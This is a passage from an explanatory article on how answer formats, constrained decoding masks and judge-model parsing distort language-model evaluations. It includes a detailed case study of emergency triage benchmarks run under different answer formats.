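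The JSON object can also contradict the text before it. One reply ended "The final answer is $52,500", and the model then recorded 52. The mask had probably allowed only digits, so the comma ended the number, just as a mask can cut "No, unless..." down to "No". In another case, the answer was 0 in the text and 30 in the object. Both written answers were already wrong, so the mismatches didn't affect accuracy scores. In a decision study, each mismatch would record a choice the model had not made.

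Delaying the mask clearly helps such studies because the evaluator keeps the free reply and can compare it with the recorded choice. If the schema also allowed the values "conditional" and "declined", the model would not have to turn a hedge into a decision at the end.

### Three kinds of constraint

Four of the same researchers studied the mask again in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026). Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on GSM8K, Last Letter, a version of Last Letter with eight names, and problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. They compared the models with and without a mask in three set-ups, keeping the prompt and expected format the same in each comparison. The set-ups were reasoning inside a JSON field, two-pass generation, and free reasoning followed by JSON.

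Besides constraints on the format and the permitted answers, the experiments tested constraints on the reasoning, which made the model begin its reasoning with a fixed phrase, "Let's think step by step". The effect was mixed. On the AIME problems, the constraint raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered Qwen3.5 4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

The other two constraints almost always left accuracy level or raised it, sometimes by a great deal. These are results for Last Letter:

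| Model and set-up | No mask | Format enforced | Format and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, all in JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, all in JSON | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, free reasoning then JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, free reasoning then JSON | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The jump in the first row probably has little to do with solving the task. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as wrong if it doesn't follow the required form exactly. They fail a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off a block of code), although they acknowledge that many programs accept it. The effect is clearest for Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, where only 0.2% of its unmasked JSON replies were readable under this rule and its accuracy was 0%. With the mask, its accuracy was 86.7%. A more tolerant parser might have recovered much of that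 accuracy from the unmasked replies.

In the middle rows, Llama 3 scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first, with the same mask in both set-ups. The mask could guarantee the output's format, but it couldn't make up for poor reasoning when the model reasoned inside JSON.

Requiring exactly four letters helped by correcting slips. In one reply, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". The mask required a fourth letter, which made the answer "oyaa". Nguyen and colleagues describe this as keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning. It is useful when the answer's length is known, but it relies on information about the right answer that an evaluator of open decisions doesn't have.

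Lee and colleagues found that the mask lowered scores by 1.6 points, while Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Much of the difference comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in a broken format, so fixing the format could raise scores only a little. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for such answers, so every reply the mask repaired counted as a gain. The October experiments also restricted the answers themselves in the main comparisons. Both teams agree that asking the model to reason inside a format causes most of the loss.

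### What the proof guarantees for decisions

Nguyen and colleagues support their results with the proof mentioned earlier, that a mask can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the correct answer is allowed. Let Y* be the correct answer, written as a sequence of T tokens, and let Z_t be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t, given the part of Y* already written. Then

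P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

If the mask blocks a token with positive probability at any step in generating Y*, at least one Z_t is below one and the probability of Y* rises. The proof also requires at least one allowed token with positive probability at every step.

The proof's assumption of fixed reasoning limits where it applies. When a model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask is already active and can change the reasoning steps. Nguyen and colleagues say the effect on accuracy is then indeterminate in general. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the small loss that Lee and colleagues measured with a mask that covered both the reasoning and the answer.

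Nothing in the derivation uses the fact that Y* is correct. The same inequality holds for every allowed answer, right or wrong, and each can take probability from the blocked ones. What matters in a decision study is how the allowed answers share that probability. Write Z(A) for the product of the Z_t along answer A, and Z(B) for the product along answer B. Dividing one equation by the other gives

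P_constrained(A) / P_constrained(B) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [Z(B) / Z(A)]

The ratio between the probabilities of two choices stays the same only if Z(A) equals Z(B). *AdapTrack* (2025) proposes a decoding method that avoids changing this ratio. Its formal goal is for any two valid outputs to keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, Z is 1 for "Yes" and 0.1 for the bare "No", so "Yes" stays at 40% while the bare "No" rises from 6% to 60%. Neither answer loses probability, as the proof guarantees, but "Yes" goes from almost seven times as likely as the bare "No" to less likely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same effect as an amplification of improbable outputs.

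If the choices are the single tokens A and B and the reply ends there, the mask acts at the same position for both and divides both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio is more likely to change when the choices are phrases, especially if one of them often begins a longer, conditional answer.

The guarantee doesn't cover a refusal or a condition that the schema leaves out. Adding models or questions to the evaluation doesn't help, because no run can produce such an answer.

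A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes close to this case. They asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Disappointing". When restricted to the two original labels, Qwen3 4B was right on 92.6% of reviews, the same as with no restriction. With the substitutes, it was right on 83.4%, and the other three models lost between 5 and 10 points. The prompt was the same throughout. Blocking the words the model would have used changed whether it called a review positive or negative in a noticeable share of cases, even though it still had five words available for each side.

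### Very small models

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, reports much larger losses from the mask. He tested three models small enough to run on a phone (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters), giving each 1,000 simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. When only the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of replies fitted the schema and 19.7% had the right answer. With a mask that allowed only an answer field, all replies fitted the schema and 11.0% had the right answer. The share of replies that fitted the schema but had the wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

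The main comparison is weaker evidence against the mask than it looks. The 19.7% includes right answers in unusable JSON, and the share of replies that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. On arithmetic, the share both right and usable rose from 3.3% to 5.3%, while the share with the right answer in any form fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. The less constrained replies probably left room for some working, which an answer-only schema removes. If so, the reasoning wasn't held fixed, and the proof doesn't apply.

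Ray's other main result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, every entry fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced the schema, every entry still fitted, so a calendar program would have accepted them all, but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

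A mask that blocked only invalid entries should have changed almost nothing, because the model was already writing valid ones. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. The software may have allowed fewer entries than the schema does, for example by fixing the order of the fields, as Google's did in 2024, or the prompts may not have matched exactly. Ray describes the required object as identical in both conditions but doesn't identify the cause. The result is therefore weak evidence about masking in principle, but good evidence that evaluators should test the particular software they use, and that the content of outputs can change greatly even when all of them are valid.

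Ray recommends letting the model reason first and applying the constraint late. In a smaller test with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema and 36.5% for a schema with a field for reasons. He also reports a score of 91.5% for a calendar condition with late formatting, but a program produced its entries by rewriting those from the prompt-only condition, so the score adds no independent support.

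Small models don't always lose accuracy with the mask. SmolLM2 1.7B was more accurate with it, because its unmasked JSON was so poor. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint matched the code the researchers wanted, Gemma 2 2B benefited more than Qwen2.5 32B. When Ray repeated the answer-only test with the same models and schema but a second constrained-decoding program, the two Qwen models gave similar results but SmolLM2's accuracy changed.

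## Second models as readers of free text

Letting a model write freely avoids the losses that format instructions and masks can cause, but the evaluator then has to find the decision in the prose. The evaluator can search for a text pattern, use a model trained to extract answers, ask a general-purpose judge model, or ask the tested model to restate its choice. Every method makes errors, which can make results differ between two formats even when the model made the same decision in both.

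### How each method fails

A text pattern takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it needs a rule for replies that name several options. Recording the first option suits replies that state a decision and then explain it, while recording the last suits replies that give the reasoning first. The table applies both rules to invented replies about whether to treat a patient at home or refer him to hospital.

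| Reply | First option named | Last option named | What the reply recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Treat him at home rather than refer him." | Treat | Refer | Treat |
| "Refer him. On reflection, no: treat him at home." | Refer | Treat | Treat |
| "Treat him at home, but refer him if the fever lasts." | Treat | Refer | Treat, with a condition |
| "I'd need his age before I could say." | None | None | No decision yet |

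Each rule gets one of the first two replies wrong. A longer pattern could look for "rather than" and "on reflection", but there are many other ways to word a rejection or a change of answer. In a real mathematics case from Lee and colleagues, the correct answer was −2. The reply mentioned −2 along the way but ended with 1, and their rule-based scorer marked it correct.

A model trained on labelled replies can learn many of these variations, but it also learns any mistakes in the labels and may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of reply. A judge model needs no such training and should handle negation and reversed decisions better. However, it may supply a decision that the text doesn't contain. If its instructions allow only "treat" and "refer", it has to pick one even when the reply contains a question about the patient's age instead of a decision. This introduces a forced choice into a free-text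 evaluation, and the data then show the judge's guess as the tested model's decision.

Asking the tested model to restate its choice can also change the answer, as in two-pass generation. The second call should stay closer to the first reply if the prompt leaves out the task and allows the answer "I made no choice", although the model may still turn a hedged reply into a definite choice when asked again.

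Asking a model the original question again is different from asking it to restate its answer. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, asked eight models for advice on 600 interpersonal problems from an online forum. In a separate task, the models were given each problem again, followed by three labels (confrontation, disengagement and redirection), and chose the one that described the best course of action. Won and Hu treat the label as distinct from the advice, since a model could write a conciliatory paragraph and then choose "Confrontation".

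### Measured accuracy

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, measured how well several methods extract answers. They collected replies from more than ten models to 19 sets of questions, with answers in the form of letters, short phrases, category names or mathematical expressions. They then trained small models, also called xFinder, on 26,900 replies. GPT-4 had labelled each of these replies twice, with different prompts, and people relabelled those whose two labels differed, along with all the mathematical ones. For the final test, people labelled 4,482 replies to new sets of questions in two rounds.

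When a reply contained several possible answers, the label was the answer after the reasoning if the model had reasoned in steps, and "No valid answer" otherwise. The table compares xFinder with GPT-4 and three common evaluation programs that rely on text patterns. OpenCompass and UltraEval handled only the lettered and mathematical questions.

| Extractor | Extracted the right answer | Gave the right verdict (correct or incorrect) |
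|---|---|---|
| UltraEval | 39.8% | 70.0% |
| LM Eval Harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The two columns differ because a misread answer can still get the right verdict. If the correct option is B, the model chose C and the parser recorded D, the answer is still correctly marked wrong. A study of decisions has no correct option, so recording D instead of C is an error, and the lower figures are the relevant ones. OpenCompass's verdicts were 89% accurate, but it misread a quarter of the choices.

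Such errors can greatly change a model's score. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the three pattern-based programs scored Llama 3 8B at 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%, while xFinder scored it at 80.2%.

Patterns also worked better when the prompt told models to end with "The answer is" and their choice. LM Eval Harness extracted the right answer from 81.1% of replies in an easier test that used such prompts, compared with 67.8% in the final test, which didn't. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts, though the questions also differed. If they are right, a parser's accuracy can depend on the format instruction, which evaluators vary when they compare formats.

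xFinder's lead over GPT-4 is partly a matter of practice, because xFinder had learned the labelling rules from thousands of examples. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its 70% is a poor guide to current judges.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) checked extraction methods against human labels for 1,000 outputs and varied how strictly the prompt constrained the answer. They found that traditional methods often underestimated models, while extractor models were prone to systematic errors, which don't average out when more replies are collected.

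Judges do much better when they have something specific to look for. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared two tasks for a judge model. In one, the judge saw a question and a free-text reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. In the other, called answer matching, it also saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the reply meant the same thing. Qwen2.5 7B had written the replies, to the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π:

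π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of replies on which two readers agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when it judged correctness on its own and 0.98 when it matched replies to the reference. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 at matching.

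The checker was a program and could have misread some answers, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade replies to questions from two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

Decisions have no reference answer, but a judge model can compare the reply with each option instead. In a medical case, an evaluator could ask the judge whether the reply recommends referring the patient, then whether it recommends treating him at home. If the judge answers no to both, the evaluator records that the reply made no decision. Asking "What would this model do?" leaves the judge more room to guess. The evidence for matching replies to reference answers comes from questions with right answers, so this design would still need its own test.

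Chandak and colleagues also gave the model a multiple-choice version of the same mathematics problems, and the results agreed poorly with those from free-text answers (π = 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but had not produced the right answer on its own, so the main cause was that the options made the task easier, not parsing. Options can even give away the answer without the question. After training on the options alone, Qwen3 4B picked the right one on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 10% for guessing. In a decision study, a list of options may similarly suggest an action that the model would never have proposed.

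### How parser errors can look like a format effect

Suppose that a model in a simulated crisis escalates in 10% of runs, whatever the answer format. A parser's sensitivity, s, is the share of true escalations that it records as escalations. Its specificity, f, is the share of all other replies that it correctly records as something else. If p is the true rate, the recorded rate is

q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

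With both s and f at 95%, the parser records escalation in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of replies. Letter answers read without error would give 10%. The evaluator would see a format effect of 4 percentage points, although the model behaved identically in both formats. About a third of the recorded escalations (4.5 out of 14) would be parser errors. Collecting more replies makes this worse, because with 1,000 in each format a standard test would usually find the false difference statistically significant.

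The size of the error depends on how common the choice is. With the same parser, a true rate of 50% stays at 50%, while 90% becomes 86% and 1% becomes 5.9%. The relative error is largest for rare choices, and many of the decisions safety researchers look for are rare.

*The Format Tax* provides a real example of a rule-based scorer that exaggerated the loss on mathematics problems. An appendix compares this scorer with the judge model that replaced it, for ten models without constrained decoding. The table shows the share of answers that the scorer and the judge each counted as correct.

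| Format | Rule-based scorer | Judge model | Rejected by rules, accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 80.3% | 83.5% | 3.3% |
| JSON | 74.4% | 78.7% | 4.4% |
| XML | 74.8% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 71.9% | 82.3% | 10.5% |
| LaTeX | 73.9% | 79.6% | 5.8% |

Asking for Markdown instead of free text appears to lower scores by 8.4 points under the rule-based scorer, but lowers them by 1.2 points under the judge model. The judge rejected an answer that the rules had accepted in only about 0.1% of cases, so nearly all the disagreements lowered the rule-based score.

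Lee and colleagues decided against writing a separate extraction pattern for each format because some would have been more lenient than others. Their judge, GPT-5.4 nano, was also one of the tested models, but they argue that comparing two expressions is a different task from solving a problem. They also confirmed by manual inspection that the rules had missed correct answers.

In that experiment, scoring errors mostly lowered the scores of structured answers, whereas in the 2024 JSON study, parser errors lowered free-text scores. An evaluator therefore can't assume that such errors favour one particular format.

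Structured answers can also be unreadable. Won and Hu's program recorded a choice only if exactly one of the three labels appeared in the reply, and it could not record one in 5,505 of 235,200 cases (2.3%). In about three quarters of these, the model paraphrased or explained an action without giving its label. The others included requests for more context, replies in another language, replies with several labels, and refusals. Their judge model, GPT-4o, rated the written advice in a fixed format, and its ratings were unreadable in 1.3% of cases for one set of questions and 1.4% for another.

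Won and Hu excluded the failures, which is reasonable if they are few and evenly spread across the prompting strategies. But the main difference they report is small. Models chose confrontation in 28.8% of cases when they answered in a foreign language, and in 32.3% when they answered in English while posing as a native speaker of that language. If all the failures had occurred under one of the four strategies, that strategy would have lost almost 10% of its answers, enough to create the whole difference. This is an extreme case, but reporting the failures for each strategy would rule it out. The exact-label rule can also misread an answer without counting it as a failure, since it would record "Confrontation would be a mistake" as a choice of confrontation.

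### Correcting the recorded rate

An evaluator who knows the parser's error rates can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

p = (q + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%, which is the true figure. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

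The formula works only if the parser does better than guessing. If s + f = 1, the parser records the choice equally often whether or not the model made it, and the denominator is zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small chance variations in q produce large changes in the estimate. The estimate can also be negative: a recorded rate of 4% in the example would become −1.1%, which means only that the true rate is probably low or that the assumed specificity is slightly wrong.

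Small mistakes in the error rates also matter. With a recorded rate of 14% and a sensitivity of 95%, the corrected rate is 12% if the specificity is 97% but 8% if it is 93%. The correction could be about as large as the effect the evaluator wanted to check.

The correction fails more seriously when the parser's error rates differ between models or formats. Suppose a second model also escalates in 10% of runs but hedges more often, and the parser misclassifies some of these hedges as escalation. If the parser's specificity for this model is 85%, it records a rate of 23%. Correcting that rate with the first model's 95% specificity gives 20%, twice the true rate. The two models then appear to escalate at very different rates, and the correction makes this false difference seem more trustworthy. The evaluator therefore has to estimate s and f separately for every model and format.

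The formula also assumes that every reply either makes the choice or doesn't. With three or more categories, the evaluator needs a table showing how often the parser mistakes each category for each of the others. If conditional answers have no category of their own, even a perfect estimate of p doesn't show how often the model gave them.

### What agreement between two judges shows

Evaluators often run a second judge model and report how closely its ratings match the first's. Won and Hu had Claude Sonnet 5 repeat part of GPT-4o's rating of written advice on 13 qualities, such as directness and problem-solving. On 12 of the 13, both models gave the same one of the two main prompting strategies the higher score. The main pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of GPT-4o. This agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, and Won and Hu call for a check by human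 raters.

Suppose two judges each misread the yes-or-no decision in 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. If they misread the same replies, they agree on every reply but are still wrong on 10%. Shared errors are likely when both judges follow the same instructions and were trained on similar text. For example, both might misread "refer him if the fever lasts" as "refer" and so agree on the wrong answer.

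When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be wrong, so two judges that disagree on 18% of replies have an average error rate of at least 9%. The disputed replies are good ones for a person to read first, but checking only those would miss the replies that both judges got wrong.

High agreement can also be misleading when a choice is rare. If a model escalates in 10% of its replies, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with a careful human reader 90% of the time. Scott's π corrects for the agreement expected by chance, E. "Yes" makes up 5% of the two readers' combined labels, so E = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and π = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

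### Unclear replies and human checks

Suppose that 60 of 100 replies recommend treating the patient at home, 10 recommend referring him and 30 recommend neither. A judge that can only answer "treat" or "refer" might label anywhere from 60 to 90 replies "treat", depending on how it labels the other 30. With an "unclear" category, the evaluator can report all three numbers.

The evaluator may need to divide the "unclear" category further. "Refer him if the fever lasts" is a clear conditional answer, a refusal is a different kind of behaviour, and a garbled reply may contain no answer at all. Molfese and colleagues let their annotators choose among five reasons when a reply had no valid answer. Judges can also label difficult replies "unclear" even when they contain a decision. If this happens more often with free text than with letter answers, dropping the unclear replies biases the comparison,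 so the evaluator should report their share for each format.

Only a comparison with careful human reading shows how often a judge makes these mistakes. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to hand-label a sample that covers every category and every group they plan to compare, and to keep it out of the judge's prompt and training data. They also advise deciding in advance how much agreement the study needs. In a comparison of formats, the sample should include replies from each model in each format. The human readers shouldn't see the judge's labels, which might influence their own.

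The sample often has to be larger than evaluators expect. Estimating a specificity of about 95% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 450 replies that don't make the choice in question. Sensitivity is harder to estimate for a rare choice, because a random sample of 200 replies would contain only about 20 examples of a choice made 10% of the time. Adding replies that the judge marked as positive does not solve this, because the added replies don't include any that the judge missed.

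Human labels can also be wrong, even when a specialist provides them, as a clinician did in an audit of the triage judges covered in the next section. Fang and colleagues treat agreement between human readers as a realistic ceiling for a model. In their running example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise rated how specific students' study goals were and reached an agreement score above 0.85. If careful readers can't agree whether a reply recommends going to hospital, the reply itself may be ambiguous, and a patient might not know what to do either.

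## Emergency triage: one set of cases under four answer formats

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A triage benchmark usually requires one level of urgency per case, so either the model or a judge has to turn conditional advice into a single level.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, required the model to choose an answer. They began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched it. They had written 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and one with added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They gave the chatbot each of the 60 resulting vignettes (short written cases) in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, and some added a friend or relative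 who played down the symptoms, or an obstacle such as having no insurance.

The chatbot was instructed to give an explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence percentage. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. The chatbot was also instructed to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Three physicians had used published guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and half had two neighbouring correct levels.

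The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians had. Only four vignettes had D as their single correct level. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes acids called ketones build up in the blood.

| Vignette | Responses below D |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
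| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| All four | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The answer was C in all 33 of these responses, 28 of which concerned asthma. The 16 variants of a vignette describe the same medical problem, so the 64 responses provide much less evidence about emergencies in general than responses to 64 different cases would. One of the study's anonymous peer reviewers made this point about the whole design, arguing that the researchers had not really tested the chatbot 960 times if the variations barely affected its output.

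The under-triage rate also depends heavily on which cases are included. During peer review, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original four vignettes would lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17% (33 of 192). Mount Sinai announced that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. It also said that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly, but did not mention that the under-triage figure came from two diagnoses.

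### The reviewer's objection to the letters

The same reviewer objected to the answer format before publication. The reviewer thought the model might hedge if it could answer openly, and suggested allowing open answers and mapping them onto the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the forced format deliberately, because it maps answers to categories reproducibly and with less subjective interpretation. They kept it, tried no other prompt wording, and added a limitation to the paper saying that an open conversation might produce "hedged, multi-contingency advice".

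They also argued that the true error rate was probably higher than the one they measured, because their vignettes were complete and unambiguous and real users' messages often aren't. This argument is about the model's input and doesn't address whether requiring the model to answer with a letter changes its output.

The prompt asked for an explanation before the letter, so we can check whether the two agreed. In one asthma response that ended in C, ChatGPT Health wrote that the attack didn't appear immediately life-threatening because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and that a doctor should see the patient promptly. That explanation supports C. One DKA response told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. Its letter recorded the recommendation but not that condition. But ChatGPT Health wrote both explanations under the same instructions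 as the letters, so they don't show what it would have advised in an ordinary chat.

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Advisory Board (2026) said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for follow-up questions that add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to the later experiments, so their answer to the reviewer is the closest thing to a defence of the format.

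### The March experiment

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera made the strongest claim against the format in March 2026, in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through programming interfaces, but couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. For most of the work, they used 17 new cases, written by language models under a physician's direction, instead of the original vignettes.

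To find out which part of the prompt affected the model's choice, the researchers started with a basic prompt that required a letter answer and changed one thing at a time, using an asthma case and a DKA case. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 5 of 10 runs. The count stayed at 5 of 10 when they added the ban on outside knowledge, the ban on clarifying questions or the 150-word limit. When they let the model answer in free text, it recommended emergency care in all 10 runs.

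In the 25-run asthma experiment described earlier, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro always recommended emergency care in free text. When forced to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right in every run with either format.

Other results in the same paper show that the forced letter did not cause the failure by itself. The researchers also tried three wordings of the asthma case, all with a forced letter and five runs per model for each wording. The five models together chose emergency care in 10 of 25 runs with a structured clinical description, 12 of 25 with a message in a patient's own language, and all 25 with a very short patient message. The short message usually left out measurements, so the longer versions may have included details that made the models less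 likely to choose emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected a similar effect in ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged DKA only when the case included laboratory results.

A small check with the original prompts pointed in the opposite direction from the main result. For asthma with symptoms only, two of the five models chose emergency care on the original prompt. When the researchers removed the exam instructions and left only the patient's message, none of the ten free-text runs recommended it. The content also mattered within a single format. On the original DKA prompt without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care in all 8 variants where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only 1 of the 8 where somebody did.

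### The original vignettes in four formats

A later version of the paper, retitled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, returned to the original 60 vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave them to six models in four arms:

| Arm | Description of the case | Required answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Original wording | Explanation, letter, confidence | 81.8% |
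| Stripped prompt | Original wording | None, free text | 80.6% |
| Patient message, free text | Rewritten in a patient's language | None, free text | 78.7% |
| Patient message, letter | Same rewritten message | One letter, no explanation | 84.4% |

The original prompt copied the reference variant of each vignette word for word. For the stripped prompt, the researchers deleted only the ban on outside knowledge, the answer template, the request for a confidence figure and the line about clarifying questions. The patient messages gave the same facts in sentences instead of lists. A row of laboratory values became a message from a worried man who had been "peeing a lot" and whose results included "something called the anion gap". A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight.

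Each model answered every vignette twice in each arm, except in the stripped-prompt arm, where it answered each vignette once. A program read the letter answers. Two judge models read the free-text replies and assigned a letter to each, and the accuracy figure averages their verdicts.

When the answer instructions were removed from the original wording, so that the model answered in free text, accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 81.4% for the original prompt on the matching responses, a gap that could easily be chance. Rewriting the case as a patient message didn't lower accuracy either, as long as the model had to give a letter. Accuracy fell only when the model answered a patient message in free text, where it was 5.7 percentage points lower than with a letter answer.

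The two patient-message arms give the cleanest comparison, because the message is identical and only the required answer format differs. When the two formats gave different verdicts on the same case, the letter answer was correct 68 times and the free-text answer 22 times. Four of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with the letter, while the two Gemini models' scores changed by less than two points.

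The patient message with a letter scored 2.6 points higher than the original prompt, but the reason is harder to identify because both the wording of the case and the answer format changed. The original prompt asked for a written explanation before the letter, while the patient message allowed no explanation.

### Why the direction changed

In March, free text scored 70.1% and forced letters 63.6%, a 6.4-point lead for free text (calculated before rounding). Both formats used the same patient-style messages, so the matching comparison in the later version is 78.7% for free text and 84.4% for forced letters, which puts free text 5.7 points behind. The reversal is larger than in the headline comparison, where free text scored 78.7% and the original prompt 81.8%.

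Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for it. The March cases contained less information, and the shortest messages deliberately left out measurements that the later rewrites kept. The March comparison also changed several things at once, because the letter arm had a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation) and all the exam instructions, while the free-text arm had neither. The later letter arm only added a request for one letter to the patient's message.

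They consider the judging step the most important reason, because a judge has to reduce a reply with several conditions to one of four levels. This helps explain why free text scored lower in the later experiment, but not the reversal by itself, since judge models also read the free-text replies in March. The March cases may have been easier to judge. Seven of the 17 were emergencies, including a stroke, meningitis and appendicitis, and a free-text reply about a stroke probably advises going to hospital without adding conditions. The original set has only four vignettes in which emergency care is the single correct answer, and they describe patients who are still alert or able to speak in full sentences.

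Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage performance. The March result still shows only that, for three models on one asthma case, requiring a letter answer made the recorded decision worse, and the later experiment found cases in which the same requirement made it better.

### Diabetic ketoacidosis without laboratory results

The vignette for DKA without laboratory results shows how this can happen. A 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is very thirsty, urinates often and feels slightly sick, but is alert and can keep water down. When the six models answered the patient message in free text, all their replies gave roughly the same advice. They said the symptoms looked like DKA, so the patient should check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check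 them.

None of the four levels matches this plan. "Today" is sooner than the 24 to 48 hours of C, but it isn't the unconditional "now" of D. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so they mostly treated "be seen today" as C. One judge assigned D to 3 of the 12 replies, and the other to 6. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

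The benchmark counts C as an under-triaged emergency and D as correct. Yet the written plan would send this patient to the emergency department if the test results were bad or the tests were unavailable. The matching vignette with laboratory results includes bad ones, with a glucose level of 320 mg/dL (normal is at most 100) and a ketone level about seven times the normal limit. Given those results, the models recommended the emergency department in all 12 free-text replies. The C therefore reflects when the judge read the plan, which was before anyone had done the tests.

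Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that the advice was the same in both formats and only the scoring differed. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the prose and the letter are separate responses. A model that chose D may have had the same conditional plan in mind and chosen the more urgent option to represent it, or having to give a single letter may have made it more cautious. The letter arm allowed no explanation, so the stored replies don't show which happened.

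An evaluator could narrow down the cause by showing each model its own written plan and asking which of the four letters describes it. If the answer were nearly always D, the judges and the models would be assigning the same borderline advice to different letters. But the second call could change the decision, as in any two-pass design. The next section covers another approach, which is to look for the effect inside the model.

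### Emergency under-triage by format

The table shows how many responses counted as emergency recommendations on the four vignettes behind the original 51.6%. Where the two judges disagreed, it shows both counts.

| Vignette | Original prompt | Stripped prompt | Patient message, free text | Patient message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with laboratory results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
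| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
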